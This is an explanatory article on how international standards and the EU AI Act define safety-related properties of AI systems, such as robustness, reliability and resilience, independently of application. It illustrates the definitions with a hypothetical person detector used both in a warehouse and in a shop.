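# Safety-related properties of AI systems and how they are defined independently of application

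## Safety, risk and the parts of a machine-learning system

Safety-related properties of AI systems are general properties that engineers can use as premises when they argue that the risk of a particular use is tolerable. The best known is robustness, which is roughly the ability to maintain a level of performance when circumstances change. Standards bodies and researchers mostly define these properties without naming any use, so the same definition of robustness has to apply to both a medical scanner and a forklift truck. Such definitions give people who build very different systems a common vocabulary, and they allow a developer to measure a system before anyone has decided what to use it for. But injuries happen to particular people in particular places, so it is not obvious how far a definition that leaves out both can support a claim about safety.

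The vocabulary comes from functional safety and machine learning. Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with control and protection systems that must work correctly to keep people from being hurt. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, applies across industries. Machine learning builds software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules. The main attempt to bring the two fields together is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) prepared it. At the time, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. Part of the difficulty is that functions built by machine learning are "less specification-driven and more driven by observation of the data", whereas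 the older safety methods begin from a written specification.

### The documents and how much force they have

ISO and IEC publish several types of document, and the type limits what a document may contain. Their drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) separate normative from informative elements. Normative elements state a document's scope or set out provisions. The strictest kind of provision is a requirement, which is an objectively checkable criterion that anyone claiming conformance must meet. Drafters mark requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Informative elements only help the reader understand or use the rest of the document.

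An International Standard is the full form of ISO or IEC document and is adopted by consensus. Examples are ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary, and IEC 61508. ISO or IEC publish a Technical Specification, which may contain requirements, when the subject is still developing or consensus is in doubt but an International Standard may be agreed later. They publish a Publicly Available Specification, such as ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, to meet an urgent market need. It is based on consensus among the experts in a working group or an outside organization, and ISO keeps it in force for at most six years. A Technical Report provides information such as survey results or the state of the art, and the drafting rules do not allow it to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions.

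TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so strictly speaking it sets no requirements for a manufacturer to meet. Ladkin (2024) cautions in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other outside bodies take both normative and informative IEC documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be, so the distinction matters less outside the committees than inside them. The 2018 edition of the ISO/IEC drafting rules makes clear that even a normative document obliges no one by itself, though a law or contract that refers to it can make it binding.

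Several of these texts are still being drafted or revised. ISO/IEC have been drafting a Technical Specification, TS 22440, on the same subject as TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is subtitled "Requirements", which a Technical Report could not be. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which covers examples of application, closed in April 2026. IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, from 2010, and a third is due in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

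### One network in two places

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to detect whether a person is in view of a camera. One customer uses the network's output to stop a driverless warehouse vehicle when a person is in view. Another uses it to count visitors to a shop.

In the company's tests, the network missed 1% of people in good light and 4% in dim light. Both customers use the same file, camera model and settings, and those rates hold in both buildings. A miss in the shop leaves the day's count one short, while a miss in the warehouse can leave a vehicle rolling towards someone.

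### Harm, risk and functional safety

TR 5469 takes its safety terms from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A wrong visitor count is not harm in this sense, even if it costs the shop money. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. In the warehouse, the moving vehicle is the hazard, and the hazardous event is that it keeps moving while somebody stands in its path. The network cannot physically hurt anyone itself, but it affects safety because the vehicle acts on its output.

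Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe the harm is. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also lists a second sense, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which comes from general risk management and covers good surprises as well as bad ones. A manager who speaks of the risk that the visitor count is wrong is using the second sense. TR 5469 uses only the first sense from its overview of functional safety onwards, and the word has that sense here too.

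On this definition, a miss rate alone does not determine risk. If people step in front of the warehouse vehicle 200 times a year, half of them in dim light, the expected number of misses is 100 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.04 = 5 a year. If the shop has 100,000 visitors a year, again half in dim light, the network is expected to miss 2,500 of them, but the risk from those misses is nil. Estimating the risk in the warehouse also requires the vehicle's speed and weight and how often a person would get out of the way in time, none of which is in the network.

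Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This definition allows some risk but does not set the limit. TR 5469 defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current state of the art", so safety depends on context whether or not a system uses AI. For example, a residual risk that people accept among trained staff in a fenced aisle might be unacceptable in a hospital corridor.

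Engineers reduce risk in a set order of preference. They first try to make the design inherently safe, for instance with a lighter or slower vehicle. They then add guards and protective devices, and finally provide warnings and instructions for users. Functional safety belongs to the second step, as does the camera that stops the vehicle. TR 5469 offers no method for using AI in the other two steps.

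The remaining terms describe that middle step. IEC 61508 calls the machine, here the vehicle, the equipment under control. A safety function is meant to bring the equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. The warehouse function is closer to the protective stop, since it has to work without anyone pressing a button. A safety-related system is the designated system that carries out such functions. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on those systems, and on any other risk reduction measures, working correctly. These other measures can include non-technical ones, such as a rule that keeps pedestrians out of an aisle. Functional safety does not apply to the shop, which has a camera, a network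 and a counter but no equipment that could injure a visitor and no hazardous event to guard against.

Early work on safety functions dealt mostly with random hardware failures, such as a cable that snaps. As software took over more of these functions, attention moved to systematic failures. These follow deterministically from some cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing or operating procedures removes them. A trained network's misses look much more like systematic failures. If a fixed network misses a man in a dark coat in one image, it will miss him every time it receives that image, and so will a second copy installed as a backup.

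Egawa and Mariani's distinction between faults and errors does not fit neural networks perfectly. They define a fault as an abnormal condition in a unit and an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. A miss is plainly an error, but it is harder to tell whether a fault caused it, because the network computes exactly the function that training produced and nothing in it need be broken. For such shortcomings, TR 5469 refers to a separate standard, ISO 21448, which includes requirements on performance limitations in functions that otherwise work as designed.

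### The model and the system around it

The AI terms come from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022). It defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. It defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data", which includes physical scale models. For machine learning, a narrower definition is enough: the model is the trained function that turns an input into an output. Its primary output is called a prediction, even when it concerns the present, so "a person is in view" is a prediction.

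People often confuse the model with the algorithm. ISO's *Machine learning (ML)* explains the difference with a program that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The learning algorithm is the method that adjusts numbers in the program until its answers are right often enough, and the model is the result of that process.

The AI system includes the model, the camera, the software that crops and passes on the images, and the procedures for using them, such as who cleans the lens and how often. The warehouse and the shop therefore run the same model in two different AI systems. A greasy lens can raise the miss rate without changing any number in the network, so the 1% and 4% figures are for the network used with a clean camera of a certain type.

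Ladkin doubts that TR 5469's description of an algorithm using a model to produce something like a prediction covers every case. His counterexample is adaptive flight control. In NASA's trials with an MD-11 airliner, the pilots moved the controls as usual, and a neural network that kept adapting during the flight translated their inputs into commands for engine thrust. Its outputs were therefore commands rather than predictions. The person detector is simpler because it only reports whether a person is present, other components act on the result, and it stops learning before it is installed. Its test results are easier to rely on because it no longer learns. TR 5469 notes that when a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour drifts from what the engineers tested.

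### Data, metrics and thresholds

The algorithm fits the model to the training data. Developers hold back other examples as validation data, which they use to compare candidate models, and test data, which they use to assess the final one. ISO/IEC 22989 requires test data to have no overlap with either of the other sets, because a model that has merely memorized its training images will score very well on them and badly on new ones. Production data are the data the system receives once it is in operation.

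Scoring a model requires labels that serve as the right answers. These are usually called ground truth, but the term overstates their accuracy, since ISO/IEC 22989 notes that labels need not match the real world. If labellers overlooked a person in a dark corner of a test image, the network gets no penalty for overlooking that person too, and the measured miss rate is too low in the very conditions where misses are most likely.

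An input distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. The same network can have different overall miss rates under different input distributions. Suppose it misses 1% of people in good light and 4% in dim light. If nine in ten people pass the camera in good light, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%. If half of them pass in dim light, it is 2.5%.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines performance as a "measurable result". Here it means a score for how well outputs match what is wanted on stated data, and a performance metric is the rule for computing that score. The choice of metric can hide failures. Accuracy, for example, is the share of all answers that are right. If only one image in a hundred contains a person, a network that always answers "nobody" is 99% accurate but misses everyone. Its recall, the share of people present that it detects, is zero. The invented detector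 has a recall of 99% in good light and 96% in dim light.

The word "threshold" has two uses. A decision threshold is a setting inside the detector. The network produces a score between 0 and 1, and the software reports a person when the score passes the set value. Lowering that value catches more people but also raises more false alarms, which make the warehouse vehicle stop unnecessarily. The miss rates of 1% and 4% apply to one setting of this threshold. "Threshold" can also mean an acceptance criterion, which is the level a measured property has to meet, fixed before the test. If the criterion is an overall miss rate of at most 2%, and nine people in ten are in good light, the detector passes at 1.3%. If it has to meet the same 2% in each lighting condition separately, it fails because it misses 4% of people in dim light. The measurements are the same in both cases, and the engineer cannot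 work out from them which criterion to adopt or why the figure should be 2% rather than 0.1%.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls for the properties of safety-related systems to be "ideally generic and application independent". The same passage accepts that data and specifications vary with the application, and that engineers select the relevant properties case by case. The report also states that what a safety function does depends strongly on its use, while standardization concentrates on the properties the function needs to reduce risk. This approach assumes that properties and use are separate enough for someone to describe the properties first and consider the use afterwards. The detector tests this assumption because its measured properties are the same in the warehouse and the shop, but it can contribute to an injury only in the warehouse.

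## How ISO/IEC 22989 and related documents define the properties

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), provides general terms for what the warehouse system and the shop system have in common. Its introduction explains that shared concepts let people compare AI products on properties such as robustness, reliability and safety, and then select a product that suits their application. The standard therefore had to define these properties independently of the application.

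ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, prepared the standard. The wording in the table comes from its *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a web page where members collected the definitions from the subcommittee's documents.

| Term | Definition in ISO/IEC 22989 | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | The measure of performance, the circumstances |
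| Resilience | "ability of a system to recover operational condition quickly following an incident" | What counts as an incident, how quick is quick |
| Reliability | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | Who intends what, over what period |
| Controllability | Property that lets a human or other external agent intervene in the system's functioning | Who intervenes, how, and how fast |
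| Predictability | Property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output" | Which people, which assumptions |
| Explainability | Property of expressing the important factors behind a result so that humans can understand them | Which factors, which humans |
| Transparency (of a system) | Property that relevant stakeholders can obtain appropriate information about the system | Which information, which stakeholders |
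| Trustworthiness | "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way" | Whose expectations, what proof |

Each definition begins with an ability or property, followed by what the system maintains, regains or makes possible for people. The definitions of robustness and resilience also include a condition, which is any circumstances for robustness and the time after an incident for resilience. Most of the others mention people instead. No definition names a task, an industry or a type of equipment. Robustness and resilience are defined for "a system" of any kind, so both terms could also apply to systems without AI, such as a suspension bridge.

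The definitions are general partly because SC 42 borrowed from other documents. It took its definition of reliability from ISO/IEC 27000, a vocabulary for information security. It adapted its definition of predictability from one about the assumptions that individuals, owners and operators make about personal data and its processing, replacing those people with "stakeholders" and the personal data with "outputs".

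Words such as "intended", "appropriate" and "relevant" let the definitions depend on the application without naming it. If a shop manager wants only a rough count of visitors, a detector that consistently misses 2.5% of them behaves as intended and is reliable. The same miss rate is a defect in the warehouse, because the manager there intends the vehicle to stop for everyone. According to a note to the definition of trustworthiness, the characteristics that apply depend on the context or sector, and on the product, data and technology.

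An explanation concerns a particular result, whereas transparency concerns information about the system as a whole. If the detector's software highlights the part of the image that led it to report a person, it offers an explanation, even if that part actually shows a coat on a hook. A note to the definition of explainability clarifies that explaining a course of action does not mean arguing that it was the best one. Transparency covers information such as the system's data sources, labelling rules and limitations, including the 4% miss rate in dim light. ISO/IEC 22989 separately defines transparency for organizations, which covers how they communicate their activities and decisions.

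Two neighbouring entries, verification and validation, differ in whether they depend on the application. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements, while validation means confirming that it fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". An engineer can verify that the detector misses at most 4% of people in dim light without knowing who will buy it, but can't validate it until it has a specific intended use.

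### Taking "under any circumstances" literally

On a literal reading of the robustness definition, no useful camera-based detector is robust. In complete darkness, the images don't show whether somebody is standing in the aisle, so the network's output cannot depend on whether somebody is there. If the network reports a person in a share *p* of dark images, it misses a share 1 − *p* of the people and raises a false alarm in a share *p* of the images of an empty aisle. The two error rates add up to 100%, however well the network is trained.

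A useless detector, on the other hand, can count as robust. Software that reports a person in every image would keep the vehicle from ever moving, but its miss rate is zero in daylight, dim light and darkness, so it is perfectly robust if performance is measured by miss rate.

The word "maintain" causes another problem, because it means a system's performance is compared only with its own performance in other conditions. Suppose a second detector misses 10% of people in both good and dim light, while the original misses 1% in good light and 4% in dim light. The second detector is more robust by the ISO/IEC definition because its performance does not change. But with the warehouse's 200 encounters a year, half of them in dim light, it would miss 20 people a year and the original only 5.

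SC 42 used nearly the same definition in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, its 2021 overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. It explained in a note that the report deals mainly with input data, for example a change of domain, but that the definition is broader so as not to exclude hardware failure and other circumstances. The word "any" avoids the omissions of a finite list, but nobody can test a system under every circumstance.

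Anyone who uses the term therefore has to state the circumstances, the measure of performance and how much decline is acceptable. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same list and argues that each item depends on how the system is used. For instance, makers of self-driving cars have to guard against inputs that an attacker has manipulated, while an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus may not need to. The paper concludes that a system can be robust in one context and not in another. Whether a system counts as robust does depend on context, but it is less clear that the measurements behind that judgement do. The miss rates of 1% and 4% are the same in both buildings, and anyone can report them along with the lighting in which they hold.

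### Three properties in one power cut

Suppose a lighting circuit in the warehouse fails at 14:00. The voltage drop also makes the detector's computer restart, so the detector produces no output for two minutes. From 14:02 the detector works under dim emergency lamps and misses 4% of people instead of 1%. At 14:30 an electrician restores the light, and the miss rate returns to 1%.

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance in bad circumstances. In this case, the miss rate quadrupled in dim light, which counts against robustness. On the broad reading in TR 24029-1, the two minutes without output also count against it, because a voltage drop is a circumstance too.

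Resilience concerns recovery, and the computer recovered in two minutes. Whether that is quick depends on the use. The shop would lose two minutes of counting, while a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 180 metres in that time unless its designers made it stop whenever the detector's output stops.

An afternoon is too short to judge reliability, because consistency only shows over a longer period. If such outages occur at random, at a steady rate of two per 1,000 hours of operation, the chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without one is e^(−0.016), or about 98.4%. A system can also have one of the three properties (reliability, resilience and robustness) without having another. A detector that restarts every hour but is back within a second is resilient but unreliable. One that runs for years without trouble in a bright hall may miss half the people when fog drifts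 in, which would make it reliable in the hall but not robust to fog.

The 98.4% figure needed a period of time and a rule for what counts as a failure, and the definition of reliability in ISO/IEC 22989 contains neither. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a specification from the same year, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required without failing, for a stated length of time and in stated conditions, which is closer to what an engineer can calculate.

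### Which property is part of which

The committees do not agree on how robustness and reliability are related. In ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, robustness is one part of reliability, alongside maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that robustness instead includes reliability and resilience in ISO/IEC TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness, and in a draft of ISO/IEC 22989. The two arrangements cannot both be right, because each property would then contain the other and they would be the same property, which the power cut example shows they are not.

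If a test report states that a system meets all its reliability requirements, that statement also covers robustness under ISO/IEC 25059, but it may not under other definitions. The introductions to ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, both on assessing neural networks, cite 25059's treatment of robustness as part of reliability.

ISO/IEC 25059 also changes the definition of robustness slightly, from an "ability" to a "degree", which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that robustness should be measurable. And it gives examples of the circumstances. They include unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs, external interference and harsh environmental conditions. (An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error.)

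ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a new Technical Specification that builds on 25059, shows how hard it is to keep the terms apart. It cites a later clause of ISO/IEC 22989, which says that a reliable AI system provides the required predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly" while in operation. Yet it also says that assessing reliability does not determine whether an output is factually correct, safe or robust. The proposed assessment is meant to estimate how long a system runs without failure in a specific context, and the proposal leaves the robustness of neural networks to other projects. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it means that the proposed method does not assess the correctness that the vocabulary standard includes in reliability.

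An earlier ISO/IEC outline for the same project describes a product built on another company's language model. When that company updates the model, its output may no longer have the format the product needs, and the product fails. This is a question of quality or adaptability for the language model, but a reliability failure for the product. So even with a fixed definition, the name for the problem depends on where people draw the boundary of the system. Each real-world example in the outline has an "operational profile", which describes who uses the system and what counts as a failure. For self-driving cars being tested, a failure includes any situation in which the test driver has to take over to drive safely.

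### Older and rival wordings

SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, from an online guide to systems engineering, gives an earlier, narrower definition, worded by ISO, IEC and the engineering institute IEEE in 2010. It defines robustness as how far a system or component still works correctly when it receives invalid inputs or when its surroundings put it under stress. Working correctly is a stricter requirement than maintaining a level of performance, so the rival detector, which misses 10% of people in any light, would no longer rank as more robust.

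The older wording covers fewer conditions, however. A photograph of a man crouching under a tarpaulin is a valid input, and taking it puts no stress on the camera, so a detector's failure to spot him would not count against its robustness in the 2010 sense. This gap matters less for ordinary software, for which a typical problem is an invalid input, such as a letter typed where the program needs a number. A trained network can fail on valid inputs simply because they differ from its training data, and the word "unseen" in ISO/IEC 25059 covers such cases.

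In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 says any circumstances. NIST's definition is achievable, but it sets no minimum number of circumstances, so two might be enough. NIST also treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on governing changes to AI systems, draws on NIST to describe reliability as continued correct operation under expected conditions and over time.

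The word "expected" makes the distinction between reliability and robustness depend on the application. Half of the encounters in the warehouse happen in dim light, so dim light is an expected condition there and the 4% miss rate measures reliability. In a shop with bright lights all day, dim light would be a disturbance, and the same 4% would measure robustness.

Researchers use "robustness" even more loosely. Tamponi and colleagues list meanings from computer vision that range from a score on held-out test images to resistance to attacks. They also cite a definition that concerns errors in a model's parameters rather than unusual inputs. If two papers each report that a network is robust, the researchers may have measured different things.

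### Different definitions within one committee

SC 42's matrix shows that its own documents also differ from one another, most clearly on autonomy. In ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. In TR 29119-11, which gives guidelines on testing AI-based systems, autonomy is the ability to work for sustained periods without human intervention. The driverless warehouse vehicle is autonomous under the testing guidelines but not under ISO/IEC 22989, because it cannot change its own goal of carrying goods. TR 24028 defines an autonomous system as one that follows its own rules as a result of self-learning.

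Definitions of bias vary just as much. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. This definition is neutral, because some differences in treatment are harmless or even intended, as when a person detector treats people differently from boxes. TR 24028 defines bias as favouritism, which sounds like a fault. TR 29119-11 defines it as a measure of the distance between a model's prediction and a "desired fair prediction", so someone first has to decide what would be fair.

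TR 29119-11 defines explainability as a level of understanding of how the system reached a result. Under this definition, explainability varies with the user, because an expert and a new warehouse worker could understand the same highlighted image to different degrees. The ISO/IEC 22989 definition concerns what the system expresses, although it also requires that humans can understand what is expressed.

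The matrix was made when several of these documents, including TR 5469, were still drafts. It marks many of the definitions in TR 24028 and TR 29119-11 as deprecated early versions, so SC 42 was evidently trying to make its terminology more consistent. But both reports had already been published, and Wang and colleagues were still comparing the reports' definitions with the newer ones in 2024.

### Safety and the two meanings of risk

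ISO/IEC 22989 does not define safety in its list of trustworthiness terms, so readers have to find a definition elsewhere. The entries are in near-alphabetical order, and "robustness" (3.5.12) comes directly before "stakeholder" (3.5.13), with no entry for "safety" between them. The later clauses on trustworthiness have headings for robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency and bias, but not for safety. The introduction does name safety among the properties people can use to compare AI products, and a note lists it as a characteristic of trustworthiness.

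Related documents give two definitions of safety. TR 24028 uses the familiar one, freedom from risk that is not tolerable. TR 29119-11 defines safety as the expectation that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. This second definition does not mention tolerable risk. If engineers expect five misses a year in the warehouse and think some will endanger people, the system is not safe under TR 29119-11. It could still be safe under TR 24028 if people accept the remaining risk.

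ISO/IEC 22989 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". SC 42 took this definition from ISO 31000, a standard on risk management for organizations of all kinds. The definition is broader than the one used in functional safety, which covers only harm.

The two meanings of risk give different results for the same detector. If the shop's objective is a count within 1% of the truth, a miss rate of 2.5% creates risk in the ISO 31000 sense but none in the functional safety sense. In the warehouse, the ISO 31000 sense covers both injuries and late deliveries caused by false alarms that keep stopping the vehicle. It even covers the chance that the detector works better than the company planned. A single risk score that adds these together would be of little use to a safety engineer, because fewer late deliveries could offset more injuries.

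Mixing the two meanings of risk within one document can produce odd results. TR 24028 takes its definitions of harm and safety from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO and IEC use for safety matters, but takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000. Substituting that definition of risk into the definition of safety makes safety freedom from intolerable effects of uncertainty on objectives. A visitor count bad enough to ruin the shop's planning would then make the counter unsafe, which the committee surely did not intend. Anyone who takes AI terms from SC 42 and safety terms from IEC 61508 therefore has to check which definition of risk applies in each sentence.

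### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk much as functional safety does, but it covers fundamental rights as well as injury and damage. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after its release, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

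"Appropriate" is a more realistic standard than "under any circumstances", since what is appropriate can depend on the system's purpose. But Article 15 gives no metrics or thresholds. It also uses "resilient" differently from ISO/IEC 22989, where resilience means recovering quickly after an incident. In Article 15, a system that is resilient to errors seems to be one that withstands them, which is closer to robustness in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. A company could therefore show that its detector restarts within a second without showing much about whether it meets this part of the law.

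The legislators left the details to harmonised standards, which are European standards meant to turn the Act's general duties into technical guidance. In November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues found that the only international standard on robustness adopted in Europe was TR 24029-1. As a Technical Report it contains no requirements, and they describe it as highly generic. They expect a planned extension, ISO/IEC 24029-3, to add tests and metrics, but it covers only neural networks and they doubt it will be specific enough. They propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles and adding domain-specific standards that identify the relevant risks.

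The Act's provisions have been taking effect in stages since August 2024. The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) without modification as a European standard in June 2023. The definition of robustness "under any circumstances" is therefore part of a European standard, but that alone does not make it the legal meaning of the word in Article 15.

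### Amendments to ISO/IEC 22989

The 2022 edition predates the spread of chatbots, and SC 42 has been updating it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce new content such as text or images. Voting on the draft closed in November 2025, and publication of the European version is planned for March 2027.

The ISO/IEC draft adds definitions of generative AI systems, large language models, prompts and several types of neural network. It adds no trustworthiness terms, so robustness, reliability and the other properties keep their 2022 wording. The draft also defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, "a wide range of tasks in one or more domains". The developer of a foundation model has to describe its properties with far less idea of what the model will do than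 the developer of the person detector, who could at least guess that somebody would use it to stop a vehicle. A foundation model also has no single "intended behaviour" to compare it with.

The draft also introduces safety alignment. It describes AI alignment as the effort to bring the use and outcomes of AI systems into line with human values and expectations, and safety alignment as the part of this effort that puts safeguards into the system and its use. The draft adds this text to the clause on societal impact rather than the one on trustworthiness, and none of its new entries defines safety.

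Two further projects are at an earlier stage. In August 2024, SC 42 registered ISO/IEC 22989-2, a separate vocabulary for AI in healthcare. Its terms would apply only to that field, whereas the 2022 standard has a single set of terms for every field. In October 2025, SC 42 registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, whose title does not say what the amendment covers.

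## Which properties count as safety-related

ISO/IEC 22989 describes more properties than any one safety argument needs, so engineers have to choose among them. For road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as PAS 8800, treats safety-related properties as a subset of the general AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989. According to ISO's abstract, developers can use them to construct "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". Unreasonable risk is the car industry's counterpart of intolerable risk. An assurance claim is the conclusion of an assurance argument, a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

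This purpose implies a test, which starts with a complete argument that the risk of some use is tolerable. A property in the argument's premises is safety-related for that use if the conclusion no longer follows when only that property is removed. Properties that the conclusion does not depend on may still be worth having for other reasons.

The free opening pages of the ISO document state the subset rule but do not list the subset. An annex of about two pages on safety-related properties is in the paid part. The test above is therefore an inference from the stated purpose, and the annex may word the selection differently.

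PAS 8800 takes its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety terms, in which case the safety terms apply. Of the two meanings of risk, therefore, only the chance of harm applies to road vehicles. "Validation" also needs such a rule. As ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes, machine learning developers use it for checking during training whether the model has stopped improving. In functional safety, it means checking the finished system against its intended use.

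PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for an assurance argument that each project has to build for itself, and does not set detailed requirements for a product's characteristics. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for such requirements to be possible. The document also leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so a team choosing properties already has safety requirements to work from, such as braking for pedestrians. A use-case report from BSI, the British standards body, likewise covers the safety requirements allocated to the AI system and the development of the assurance argument before the system's design.

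### Robustness, explainability and fairness

Robustness passes the test. A safety argument for the warehouse vehicle needs a premise about how often the detector misses people in dim light, because half of the 200 encounters a year happen in dim light and nobody can estimate the risk in those 100 without it. But the result depends on the rest of the argument. If a light sensor halted the vehicle whenever the aisle became dim, the argument would rely on the sensor and would no longer need a premise about the detector's robustness to dim light.

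Explainability affects safety less directly. Highlighting the part of an image that led to a detection can show whether a test result will hold elsewhere, but it does not make the vehicle stop any sooner. Suppose everyone in the test images wore a yellow safety vest, and the highlighting falls on the vest every time. The measured miss rate of 1% is then a poor guide to how often the system would miss a visitor in a grey jacket. The explanation helps to check another premise, that the test results carry over to the people in the warehouse.

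Explainability can also matter when a person has to act on what the system does. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over. An explanation might have prevented that. The report also warns that a clear and coherent explanation can be inaccurate or incomplete, and that explainability sometimes reduces the quality of the decisions. An engineer who relies on a misleading highlight could end up with a worse argument than one who has no highlight.

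Fairness is safety-related whenever unequal treatment means unequal exposure to injury. Suppose a worker in a wheelchair accounts for 10 of the 200 encounters each year, and the detector misses this worker 20% of the time, or twice a year. If the yearly total is still 5 misses, the overall miss rate is 2.5%, but this worker has 5% of the encounters and 40% of the misses. An argument based on the overall rate would not account for this difference. PAS 8800 refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24027, a report on bias, for help with safety-related properties.

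In other uses, fairness is not safety-related. A network that unfairly rejects loan applications may break the law, but a rejected application is not harm in the functional safety sense. Fairness is also not sufficient for safety, since a detector that missed 20% of people in every group would treat the groups equally but still miss 40 people a year.

The same test can exclude protection against deliberate attack. TR 5469 advises engineers to analyse who might attack a system and who would suffer. It accepts that leaving out protection is sometimes appropriate if the only possible victims are the attackers. It adds that properties which protect against attack can conflict with those that functional safety needs. A company therefore can't simply collect as many good properties as possible. For example, a password on the emergency stop would keep intruders from halting the vehicle, but it would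 also delay a worker who needs to halt it at once.

### From a property to an acceptance criterion

TR 5469 has a procedure for turning a chosen property into something engineers can check. It is meant for AI technology that existing functional safety standards cannot handle on their own, and it starts by dividing an AI system into three stages:

1. Data acquisition brings in the inputs.
2. Knowledge induction turns data and human knowledge into a model, and includes training.
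3. Processing and generation of outputs applies the model to new inputs.

TR 5469 uses these stages to add the data as another point of view. It describes the life cycle separately, so the stages are not a project timetable.

At each stage, engineers name the desirable properties, break each one into topics, and look for detailed methods that address each topic. They use these methods to derive acceptance criteria, which may include thresholds. The criteria become part of an overall argument about risk.

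An annex applies this to a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send images to a neural network that estimates distances. Other software turns the distances into a 3D view and checks it for safety violations, which trigger a protective stop. The annex deals only with the network and its output, because existing standards cover the rest.

| Property | Main question in the warehouse example | Stages |
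|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | What must the network do, and which images, and how many, are enough for training? | All three |
| Domain shift | What if the place of use differs from the training environment? | Induction, processing |
| Verifiability | How can engineers assess performance and relate it to standards for safety sensors? | Induction, processing |
| Robustness | How well does the network withstand input changes from hardware, surroundings or ageing? | Acquisition, processing |
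| Interpretability | Are the results understandable, and do they match the safety requirements? | Induction, processing |
| Explainability | Do engineers understand the model's components and the reasons for the design? | Induction |

Domain shift is out of place in this list because it is a condition, a change between training and use, rather than a property of the system. The property meant is how well the system copes with that change, which could mean two things. The warehouse example concerns what happens when the surroundings differ. A second example in the same annex, in which a network detects pedestrians from a car, concerns whether the network is still operating in its training domain. One detector might flag every foggy image but miss three times as many people in fog, while another might keep its miss rate at 1% without registering the fog. An acceptance criterion has to state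 which of these abilities it concerns.

The annex is also inconsistent in naming the explainability row. It introduces the row's question under the name "transparency", but its table of stages uses "explainability", which is a different property in ISO/IEC 22989. The table does not assign robustness to knowledge induction, although TR 5469 elsewhere recommends improving robustness through adversarial training, which means training a network on deliberately misleading inputs.

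The pedestrian example's list shares specifiability, interpretability, domain shift and a version of robustness with the warehouse list, but it adds generalization, diversity and confidence, and leaves out verifiability and explainability. Generalization concerns whether the network can handle inputs that lie between its training examples, and diversity concerns using several different networks or data sets. Both examples involve a neural network, a camera and a moving vehicle, so it is hard to see why only the car should need generalization, or only the platform verifiability. The lists probably differ more because of who wrote each example than because of any difference in the hazards.

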